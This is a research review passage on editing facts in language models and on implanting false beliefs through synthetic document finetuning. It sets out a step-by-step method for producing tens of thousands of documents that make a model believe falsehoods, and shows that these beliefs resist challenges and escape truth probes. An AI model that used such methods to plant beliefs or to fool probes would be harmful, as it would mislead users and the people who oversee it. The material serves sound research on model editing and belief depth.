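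A separate Bayesian model serves as the ideal reasoner. It starts with a count of 1 for every possible answer, adds 1 for each sentence that gives that answer, and divides each count by the total. Suppose there are three schools, and seven sentences place Arthur at A, two at B and one at C. The counts are 8, 3 and 2, so the probability of A is 8/13, or about 0.62. The model also counts how often people from each school have each occupation, and uses the sum above to find the probability that Arthur is an architect.

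The Bayesian model treats an edit as extra evidence, just enough to raise the probability of the new fact to 0.95. Changing Arthur's school to B would take 187 more sentences supporting that fact, since (3 + 187)/(13 + 187) = 0.95. Most editing benchmarks instead treat the new fact as certain.

Hase and colleagues edited the language model with a method similar to ROME and compared the results with the ideal reasoner's on 5,000 test cases. In one case, they changed Grace Stone Coates's school to San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but did not change her occupation.

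The table shows the average results for edits that should have changed the downstream answer.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the downstream fact | 97% | 1% |
| Mean error in the downstream probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on the downstream relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edit seems to have spread too little. The right answer changed in all of these cases, so a model that ignored the edit and repeated its old answers would also fall from 97% to about 1%. The fall therefore does not mean that the edit destroyed what the model knew about people's occupations. Facts about other subjects also hardly changed. By contrast, most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues sorted in RippleEdits were new errors or refusals.

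The edit did not spread to the model's judgment of whether the same fact was true. The model completed "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university, but still did not judge the full sentence true. The probability of completing a sentence with the new fact and the probability of calling that sentence true both express the model's credence, but the average difference between them rose from 0.38 to 0.53 across these cases.

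The model's small size limits what we can conclude. The 70-billion-weight model that Slocum and colleagues used is over 800 times larger. The smaller model also never seems to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. Their model's downstream probabilities were already off by 0.34 on average before any edit.

The editing method may not be the cause either. Only about 20% of the facts had a known upstream fact, and the model was trained on the text five times, so it could have memorised each person's occupation without learning that it depended on their school. An edit to the school would then not have carried over to the occupation. The ideal reasoner had an advantage because Hase and colleagues specified which relations depended on which.

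### Tests on larger models

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, edited the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2 to move things into new categories, for instance by making a cobra a kind of dog. Multiple-choice questions then tested whether the model also changed the thing's properties, such as whether the cobra now barks. When a property should have changed, the model chose the right answer 23% of the time after finetuning, which is no better than chance. It scored 43% after editing with ROME and 47% when the prompt stated the new category. Nineteen people who took a similar test averaged 86%.

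These scores are better than 1%, but the tests differ too much to attribute the improvement to model size. *TAXI* offered a short list of answers and did not measure whether probabilities changed by the right amount. It also treated typical properties as certain, although a dog, for example, may never bark.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) investigated which facts a model already knows can help it infer new ones. The researchers assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe, and finetuned models on the animals of some places without explaining the rule. A model that had learned to pair Paris with the crab could work out Munich's animal only by using its existing knowledge that both cities are in Europe.

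They repeated this with 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion weights. The models generalised much better when a simple probe could read the original answer (here, the continent) from their activations. Within each model, the correlation between probe accuracy and generalisation was 0.87 to 0.92, and it remained strong after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how accurately the model recalled the original facts. A model can therefore recall a fact without being able to use it to generalise, which may also be true of the 83-million-weight model. But these models were learning new facts, and overturning an old one may be harder.

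Other researchers have measured the size of updates when the evidence is in the prompt. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models with up to 14 billion weights. One prompt has a speaker say that they prefer reading social observers, which should raise the odds that their favourite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. By Bayes' theorem,

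new odds = old odds × P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare).

The team took every quantity in this equation from the model itself, so they were testing whether its updates followed from its own beliefs. Larger models came closer to the updates Bayes' theorem requires, but every model updated too little. Even the largest Qwen 2.5 model they tested changed its log odds by only about 48% of the required amount.

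In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error. They showed models the results of real biology experiments one at a time and asked how likely a related hypothesis was, and every model overreacted. Without reasoning, Qwen3 made updates about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell likelier hypotheses from less likely ones, but overall their probabilities were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. When Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 with a score that rewards accurate probabilities, its updates were only about 12% too large.

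These two results are compatible because a model can update less than its own beliefs imply and still more than the evidence justifies. Imran and colleagues compared each update with the model's own beliefs, while Igoe and colleagues compared it with what turned out to be true.

Current models can get very close to an ideal Bayesian reasoner when the prompt supplies everything the calculation needs. Filbry and colleagues invented classes of protein and gave models the probabilities linking each class to hidden attributes, and those attributes to experimental results. To identify a protein's class from a series of results, the models had to calculate how likely each result was for each class by summing over the possible attributes. Without reasoning, their final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points below the ideal reasoner's, but with reasoning they were nearly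 exact. In a harder version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

But the models were much less consistent across separate conversations than within one. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring above various thresholds. When each question came in its own conversation, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30.

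An edit to a model's weights has to work across separate conversations, so good reasoning within a prompt does not show that the edit will spread correctly. None of these experiments repeats Hase and colleagues' test on a large model by changing its weights and comparing its probabilities with exact targets. The closest is *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), which reports injecting a new belief into a model's activations. The model's recommendation changed to fit the new belief, while a random change to the activations had almost no effect.

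### When nobody knows the right answer

*Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, notes that it is often unclear what the single Bayesian target should be for models trained on ordinary text. Hase and colleagues give several reasons for this, all of which matter most for foundational beliefs.

The right response to evidence depends on background beliefs. The raven paradox, a puzzle published by the philosopher Carl Hempel in 1945, illustrates this. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple fits the second statement, so it should also support the first, which seems absurd.

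The puzzle can be resolved by considering how many objects the observer has yet to see, because the same apple can be much stronger evidence for an observer with fewer objects left. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that all ravens are black and that exactly one of N unseen objects is a raven of another colour. She looks at one of the N at random and finds a green apple. Her credence that all ravens are black rises from 0.5 to N/(2N − 1). If N is 1, her credence becomes 1, so the apple is decisive. If N is 2, it becomes 0.67. If N is 100, it becomes only 0.503, so the apple is almost no evidence.

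Imran and colleagues avoid this problem by judging each model against its own beliefs, and Filbry and colleagues do the same in a test based on the game Twenty Questions. But a model with absurd background beliefs can get a perfect score this way.

New information can also be consistent with several possible worlds. If we learned that Obama and Trudeau are from the same country, Obama might be Canadian or Trudeau might be American. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1979 considering the possible world most similar to our own, but it is not clear which of these would be the smaller change.

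A Bayesian can calculate what to believe after the edit, but the result depends on credences that nobody has had reason to think about. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Trudeau is American and a 1 in 100,000 chance that Obama is Canadian. If it learns that they are compatriots, it should be about 91% sure that both are American. An agent with the two credences swapped should be only about 9% sure. Beforehand, both agents would have given the same answers to any ordinary question about the two men. In a language model, differences this small may be little more than noise from training, yet they determine what it should believe after the edit.

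This is a general problem with overturning beliefs that an agent was almost certain of. The length of the year under the cube law of gravity is another example. An agent with a credence of exactly 0 in the new claim A can't calculate an answer, because P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(A) is 0.

For some edits, nobody can list the possible worlds. Hase and colleagues' ideal reasoner could predict Arthur's occupation because it had counted the occupations of other people from the same school. But no such count can show how often astronauts would have lied about their samples if the moon were made of cheese. Hase and colleagues still want to test such edits, because a method for correcting models should work even on a model's most central beliefs.

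Asking experts does not fully solve the problem. If half of them put the probability of some consequence at 10% and the other half at 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes.

### The cost of coherence

Even if every consequence had a known answer, working them all out could take too long. Suppose ten beliefs depend directly on each belief. Following the consequences of one change for three steps then means checking 1,110 beliefs, and following them for six means checking over a million. Hase and colleagues point out that people instead think about a surprising observation for a while and then get on with their lives, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*.

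*ThinkEval* (2025) builds such a limit into its test of editing. It counts an edit as successful up to n steps if nobody can deduce the old fact from the model's remaining knowledge in n steps or fewer. Testers choose n to suit the computing power available. Hase and colleagues argue that comparisons of editing methods should also control for the amount of computation used, since a method could look better only because it ran longer. More computation does not always help. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models often kept checking a correct answer for thousands of words.

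A model could save computation by working out a consequence only when someone asks about it. This would suit foundational beliefs, which have the most consequences to check. But the model might then resolve the same ambiguity differently in two conversations. If it were edited to believe that Obama and Trudeau have the same nationality, for example, it might say in one conversation that Obama is Canadian and in the other that Trudeau is American.

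### Describing the changed world

An editor can remove some of the ambiguity by describing the new world more fully. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, argue that an edit is incomplete until we know which old beliefs to hold fixed. They call these beliefs the edit's *deduction anchor*. Someone who learns that Paris is near Tokyo must give up at least one of three beliefs, and the edit alone does not determine which: that Paris is in France, that Tokyo is in Japan, or that France is far from Japan. When Liu and colleagues put edits of this kind in a prompt, models became less certain which country a city was in, and certainty seemed to drop more in models that reasoned better.

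The researchers then replaced bare facts with short descriptions of events that would make them true. This made a 7-billion-parameter chat model more certain of its answers to related questions. But some of the uncertainty that the descriptions removed was appropriate, because an ideal reasoner given only the bare fact would also be uncertain about the questions it leaves open.

A better test is whether a model can identify the questions that a description leaves open. Liu and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" to such questions. In the question-answering test, it gave that answer to only 32% of them, and about 70% of its "I don't know" answers were to questions that the description settled. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity remains when a description lacks detail.

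Fuller descriptions are most useful when the editor can choose between a few known worlds. A report that Trudeau was secretly born in Ohio to American parents would settle the question about compatriots, and a description of a world with the cube law could include the length of the year. But an editor can't describe consequences that nobody has thought of. Also, the more consequences the editor states, the less the model has to infer, so correct answers are weaker evidence that it has revised its beliefs.

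For a foundational belief, testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other is more realistic than comparing each answer with a single correct probability. For example, after an edit to the law of gravity, the model's answers about the length of the year, people's weight and the boiling point of water should all describe the same world, even when the questions come in separate conversations.

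## Why edits spread to the wrong facts, and methods that repair this

Whether editing one fact changes another depends on how the model stores the two facts, which may have little to do with whether one supports the other. The clearest example is the editing method ROME, because a single formula describes how it changes the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), after tracing where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts.

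### How ROME changes a fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an *attention* part moves information between words and a *feed-forward* part transforms it at each word separately. Meng and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. They repeated the noisy run, restoring one activation at a time to its recorded value. Doing this in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts accounted for most of this recovery.

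Meng and colleagues therefore treated a middle feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. A *key* k is a list of numbers that the layer computes mainly from the subject's name. A *value* v is the list it produces in response, which carries the subject's attributes. A matrix of weights W turns one into the other, so that Wk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

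- **k\*** is the key for "Space Needle". ROME averages it over short random texts that end with the name, so that the edit works in different contexts.
- **v\*** is the new value. ROME searches for one that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "The Space Needle is a".
- **v\* − Wk\*** is the difference between the new value and the old one. Dividing by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* scales the change so that the edited layer turns k\* into exactly v\*.
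- **C** summarises the directions in which keys usually point. According to *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024), ROME estimates it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and uses it to protect unrelated knowledge.

For any other key k, the formula implies that the layer's output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The fraction on the right is the share of the edit that reaches k. If it is zero, the edit leaves that fact untouched. Suppose that keys have only two components and that the first is usually ten times as large as the second, so C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k\* is (1, 1), a fact with the key (1, 0) receives 1% of the edit and a fact with the key (0, 1) receives 99%, because ROME puts nearly all of the change along the component that is usually small in ordinary text. Without C, each fact would receive 50%.

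ROME was quite precise. Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, and the new answer became more likely than the old one in every case and in 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that shared the old answer, that answer was still more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit and 40.4% after ordinary finetuning. When they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, some other methods also changed the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine, but ROME did not. However, the text generated after the ROME edit credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will generate plausible new claims with no basis in evidence.

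The formula may also explain why ROME changes some facts it shouldn't and misses others it should change. The key comes mainly from the subject's name, so all the facts about Pierre Curie have nearly the same key, and an edit to one replaces the value the model uses to recall any of them. This may be why Huang and colleagues found so much damage to other facts about the edited subject, such as a person's nationality. The edit doesn't change what the model has stored under "Marie Curie" about her husband's work, although it should.

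*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the original ROME could also ruin a model when edits were made one after another. This happened because its code used the averaged key in one part of the formula and the key from the original prompt in another. A revised version, r-ROME, fixed this.

### Predicting where an edit will spread

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a more general way to predict which facts an edit will reach. The *gradient* of an answer's probability lists how much that probability would rise for a small increase in each of the model's weights. If two answers have similar gradients, a change to the weights that affects one will tend to affect the other. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

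GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ)),

where qₓ and qᵧ are questions about the facts x and y, and aₓ and aᵧ are the answers. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In a model with only two weights, the gradient might be (3, 4) for "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States", (4, 3) for "DiCaprio speaks English" and (4, −3) for "Paris is in France". The first two facts have a GradSim of (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96, and the first and third have a GradSim of (3×4 − 4×3)/(5×5) = 0. If an edit changes the weights by −0.001 × (3, 4), the probability of "United States" falls by 2.5 percentage points, the probability of "English" falls by 2.4, and the probability of "France" stays the same. Real edits take larger steps, so this calculation only approximates their effects.

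GradSim does not depend on whether citizenship is evidence about language. It is also the same whichever of the two facts someone edits, whereas one fact can support the other without being supported by it.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 with ROME and MEMIT, and found correlations of up to 0.85 between GradSim, which measures how similar two facts' gradients are, and how well an edit spread. The data fell into two clusters, probably successful and failed edits, so some of the correlation may come from that split. After an edit made DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The fact and its negation had very similar gradients. When asked what language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" again instead of "Arabic". In a bilingual model, edits made in English or Chinese rarely carried over to the other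 language, and GradSim between the two versions of a fact was close to 0.

GradSim did not predict changes to facts that should have stayed the same. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, did better with CLaRE, a simpler measure that compares activations instead of gradients. For each pair of facts, it computes the cosine between the model's activations at the end of the subject's name, in a single middle layer. They edited three models with five methods and measured how much the models' output changed for facts they had not edited. Across models, methods and two measures of change, CLaRE's correlation with these changes was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim, an average relative improvement of 62.2%. CLaRE was also 2.7 times as fast and needed only a few kilobytes per fact, whereas a full gradient is as large as the model.

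The comparison somewhat favours CLaRE, because Qin and colleagues designed GradSim to predict whether the right changes reach the right facts, not how much the output changes. All five editing methods also belong to the same family as ROME, where how much editing one fact affects another depends on how similar their keys are. The similarity of two facts' activations in a middle layer should predict that effect well, but may predict the effects of finetuning less well.

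Baser and colleagues then compared 11,427 facts with one another. In GPT-J, the fact with the most close neighbours was Kate Winslet's British citizenship, which had a CLaRE score above 0.7 with 1,257 others. The next three were the places where Audrey Hepburn was buried, born and died. Almost nothing else depends on where Hepburn was buried, so a fact can be close to over a thousand others inside a model without being foundational. The scores therefore don't show which beliefs depend on a given one, but they help an editor choose which facts to check for damage.

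Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* that even the best existing editing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. To repair this, they find the few facts an edit has disturbed most and retrain the model on them, which reduced the effect by 54.75%. This restores the model's old answers but doesn't update other facts that should change because of the edit.

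### Damage and distance

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, studied *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of replacing it. In AGM theory, this is contraction. They took 584 seed topics from a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, found up to a thousand related Wikipedia articles for each, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write multiple-choice questions about them. They put the resulting 352,961 questions to versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had treated with eight unlearning methods.

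All eight methods reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target, and the damage generally faded with distance. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased, while TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. ELM's pattern was nearly identical in models from four families, which suggests that the pattern comes from the method rather than the model.

Yet the models lost far more accuracy on the original test questions than on questions about the most closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues think the methods suppress particular wordings without removing the underlying concept. If so, this is a poor contraction, because the model may still hold enough related beliefs to work out what it was supposed to give up. It may also have lost harmless knowledge of general biology.

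The benchmark measures distance by similarity of topic, which is only a rough guide to whether one fact depends on another. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearest article is about turning anthrax into a weapon, and the seventh nearest is about a data leak at the genetics company 23andMe. For Agent Orange, the nearest article is about an album of that name. A fall in accuracy near the target could therefore be either accidental damage or a proper consequence of the removal, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

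### Why models fail to reverse or combine facts

A key-value store works in one direction. The key for "Space Needle" leads to Seattle, but the key for "Seattle" doesn't lead back unless the model has stored that association too. Meng and colleagues found that changing both "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits, though they tested models that are now very old. RippleEdits also tests reversal with questions about siblings, but its scores combine these with questions that test other kinds of inference.

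The order of the layers may explain why models also fail to combine facts. To name the head of state of Ellie Kemper's country, a model must find her country and then look up its head of state. According to Meng and colleagues, the middle layers recall facts about a name, and attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the question. If the model identifies the country only in those later layers, the middle layers can no longer look up its head of state. Meng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits Shi's finding that models that fail such questions often give the intermediate answer, which here would be the country.

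Edited models fail to infer the consequences of an edit mainly for reasons other than missing knowledge. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) edited Llama 3 with a variant of MEMIT, and the model then answered 19.3% of RippleEdits' logical-generalisation questions correctly. On the questions whose connecting facts it already knew, it scored 19.5%. Stating the connecting fact in the prompt raised accuracy on composition from 33.2% to 68.4%, but raised logical generalisation only to 33.1%. The model seems to have had trouble both retrieving the connecting fact and applying the rule that linked it to the edit. It was prompted only to complete a sentence, so it might have done better with room to reason.

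A model may also have learned its beliefs from sources that disagree. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* summarises two papers by Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson, who trace inconsistent answers to what social choice theorists call a *discursive dilemma*. Suppose that three travel writers disagree about an island:

| | The ferry runs in winter | If the ferry runs in winter, the hotel is open | The hotel is open in winter |
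|---|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Writer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view can be inconsistent even when each writer is consistent. A model that adopts whatever most of its training text supports on each sentence can therefore accept both premises of an argument and reject its conclusion. Betz and Richardson confirmed in experiments that this can explain inconsistencies in a model's beliefs.

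### Reasoning aloud

If a model writes down the intermediate answer, it can then look up the next fact as usual. Zhao and colleagues' RIPPLECOT method, which shows a model worked examples, relies on this. For Ellie Kemper, the model first writes that she is now a citizen of Croatia, and then that Croatia's head of state is Zoran Milanović. With this method, GPT-J answered 80.2% of two-step questions and 79.2% of four-step questions correctly, compared with 33.8% and 11.4% after editing with ROME.

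Stronger models needed less help. Told only to think step by step, GPT-4o scored 79.1%, and the worked examples raised this to 87.9%.

The main drawback is that someone has to supply the new fact every time it matters. Zhao and colleagues stored up to 3,000 edited facts outside the model and retrieved those most similar to the model's current reasoning. Vicuna-7B still answered 85.7% of questions correctly. But retrieval by similarity works better for a fact like the new author of a novel than for a new foundational belief. A question about water's boiling point may never retrieve the cube law of gravity, because the two texts are not similar.

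### Editing the consequences as well

Another approach is to work out an edit's consequences first and write them into the weights along with it. Dong and colleagues' ChainEdit finds common patterns in Wikidata, such as that a person's mother is usually their father's spouse, and uses a language model to check which patterns hold generally. If an edit then makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the answer is Mary, it also edits Alice's mother to be Mary.

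On Llama 3, this raised MEMIT's score for logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%. The share of edits that succeeded fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject badly. With a variant that fixes this, the share fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. The gain is partly due to Dong and colleagues looking for rules about the same relations that RippleEdits tests.

The rules also treat likely consequences as certain. For example, Alice's father may have married Mary long after Alice was born. When it is unclear which belief should change, as in the Obama and Trudeau example, ChainEdit can represent both possibilities but leaves the choice to the user or another program. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially with the number of rules, which would be a serious obstacle to editing a belief with consequences in every field.

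Editing many related facts together creates a conflict that Huang and colleagues tried to manage directly. If one matrix W′ must turn the keys k₁ and k₂ into the values v₁ and v₂, then

‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖W′‖ × ‖k₁ − k₂‖,

where ‖W′‖ is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For example, if the keys are 0.1 apart and the new values must be 10 apart, the matrix has to stretch some vectors at least a hundredfold. So large a change may disturb other facts. In their measurements on GPT-J, moderately similar keys went with better spread, but very similar keys could go with worse spread when the new answers differed.

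Joint Neighborhood Optimization chooses all the new values together before it changes any weights. It penalises large differences between the values of facts with similar keys, and large changes to any fact whose key resembles that of a fact the model should keep. It cancels the edit if too many of the planned values would not produce the right answers.

On Llama 3, the method scored 63.8% for preserving a subject's other facts, compared with 49.7% for the best competing method. Removing the penalty that protects nearby facts lowered this score to 44.6%, and removing the penalty on differences between values lowered logical generalisation by 10.9 points. But only 96.2% of the method's edits succeeded, compared with 99.2% for the best competitor, and it refused 3.7% of requests. Refusal resembles screened revision, in which an agent rejects some news because it is implausible, but this method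 refuses changes because they would fit badly into the weights. The method also needs a list of the facts that should change and those that should stay, and nobody has a complete list for a foundational belief.

### Training on the model's own conclusions

Betz and Richardson have the model generate its own training data. It writes down its beliefs and what follows from them, then trains on those sentences. DebateLab@KIT reports that this substantially reduced inconsistencies, though it did not always remove them. In the second paper, on credences (degrees of belief), the model adjusted its other beliefs rationally to a newly acquired one only after this self-training. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can use its own reasoning to revise what is in its weights.

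*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) describes a similar method that starts from chosen "seed" documents. The model generates statements that follow from the seed and statements that contradict it. For example, given the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom, it generates the statement that the UK is famous for country music. The goal is a model that never assigns high probability to two incompatible statements, and that assigns high probability to whatever follows from a statement it already rates as probable. These two conditions are close to the Consistency and Closure postulates of AGM theory. A model could also satisfy them by rejecting the seed.

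Self-training takes more computation than a single edit, but it suits foundational beliefs better than rules or lists do because nobody has to foresee the consequences. However, the model has to infer those consequences correctly. A model that has just learned the cube law might still use 12 years as Jupiter's orbital period, draw further conclusions from it and then be trained on them. Synthetic document finetuning doesn't rely on the model for these inferences, because whoever writes the documents can work out the consequences beforehand.

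## Training on documents: how deeply a new belief takes hold

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model to predict text that takes a new claim for granted, much as the model learned its old claims. Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of whether a model then believes the claim. They measured *belief depth*, which is how far a claim generalises, how well it withstands challenge and how closely it resembles genuine knowledge inside the model.

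### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Describe a world.** The researchers start with several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including background, evidence and consequences. For the false claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios, the description includes an invented discoverer, a brain-imaging study and a hedge fund that used the theory to improve its forecasts by 23%.
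2. **Write varied documents.** A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It then proposes specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them. This yields 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) each, at a cost of around $80.
3. **Mix in ordinary text.** The researchers add 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the model brings up the claim where it doesn't belong. A model taught a false story about the drug Relyvrio, for example, might mention it to someone asking about careers in healthcare policy.
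4. **Train.** The chat model learns to predict the documents, though not the tags. The training changes only a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*.

When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more diverse but kept their number at 40,000, models applied the claim much more often to related subjects, though their answers to direct questions about it did not change. Models also believed the claim more strongly when the documents stated it clearly and agreed with the description of the world. The realism of the documents mattered much less, and it made no difference whether they featured famous experts, invented experts or none.

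Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified the false parts. Models still came to believe all but the least plausible claims, although they easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

One kind of warning did work. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true. Without the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary beliefs.

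### Twenty-four false facts and a hot oven

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false facts and sorted them into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 |
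| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

The researchers implanted each fact separately in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods: prompting, weight editing with AlphaEdit, and document training. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

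To measure generality, the researchers tested whether a false claim affected the model's answers to questions that didn't mention it. One false claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

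In these tests, prompted models and document-trained models both used the false facts widely, though they used the egregious ones less. AlphaEdit mostly failed, even when the researchers gave it many more versions of each edit. Document training in English also affected answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Some effects were quite distant from the false fact itself. For example, after one model learned a false law of gravity, it changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

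Some of this may be recall rather than inference. When a model trained on the Fibonacci claim estimated the tuition revenue of certain graduate programmes, it cited the invented brain study and the 23% improvement, both from the original description. Answers like this show that the model connects the claim with other subjects, but not that it can work out consequences not stated in its training documents.

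### Scrutiny, debate and longer reasoning

When Slocum and colleagues challenged the models, beliefs instilled by document training persisted better than those instilled by prompting. They told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained model still said that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly said that voters had rejected it. Document-trained models also kept most of their beliefs through four turns of debate with Claude, and often tried to persuade Claude that it was wrong.

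In scenarios where acting on a false fact would cause harm, document-trained models were much more likely to keep to subtle falsehoods and false past events than a model that had only been told to pretend. This is good evidence that the document-trained models were not merely pretending. Slocum and colleagues also trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing document training, but these models were just as easy to convince afterwards.

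Longer reasoning also had little effect. The researchers had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and encouraged it to look for contradictions, but it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that developers have not trained models to question their own firmly held beliefs, which could change. In their tests, larger models held the false beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones, but the most capable model tested was GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best models.

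### What probes can and cannot detect

The third part of belief depth concerns the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompted models passed this test but abandoned their claims when challenged, so this kind of probe cannot distinguish a deep belief from a shallow one.

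They therefore tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics they had not trained the model on. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. If the model still represented the implanted falsehoods differently from truths in some consistent way, the probe could learn to detect the difference.

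The probe identified most of the false facts, but missed all five events from after the end of the training data and three of the five from before it. No probe of this type could distinguish these eight claims from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues take a high probe error rate as a sign that the model genuinely believes a claim, but a low error rate doesn't prove that it disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents used far more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on features related to how unusual a claim was.

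### Implausible claims and foundational beliefs

The best predictor of success was the probability the model gave to the false claim before training, which Slocum and colleagues measured with multiple-choice questions. It accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of belief (r² near 0.6). A model's own rating of a claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor.

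Implausible claims also required more documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but for egregious claims it kept growing up to 40,000. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked less well. For one egregious claim, about an invented convention among programmers, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers trained for the same number of steps on only 2,000 distinct documents.

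The model that used the cube law in physics problems but rejected it when asked to criticise a text had only an incomplete belief in it. This split is consistent with either a simulator that writes as a different author for each request, or an agent that has not resolved the conflict between its old physics and the new law. In another test, where models read descriptions of both the true and the false world and chose between them, even document training produced little belief in egregious claims.

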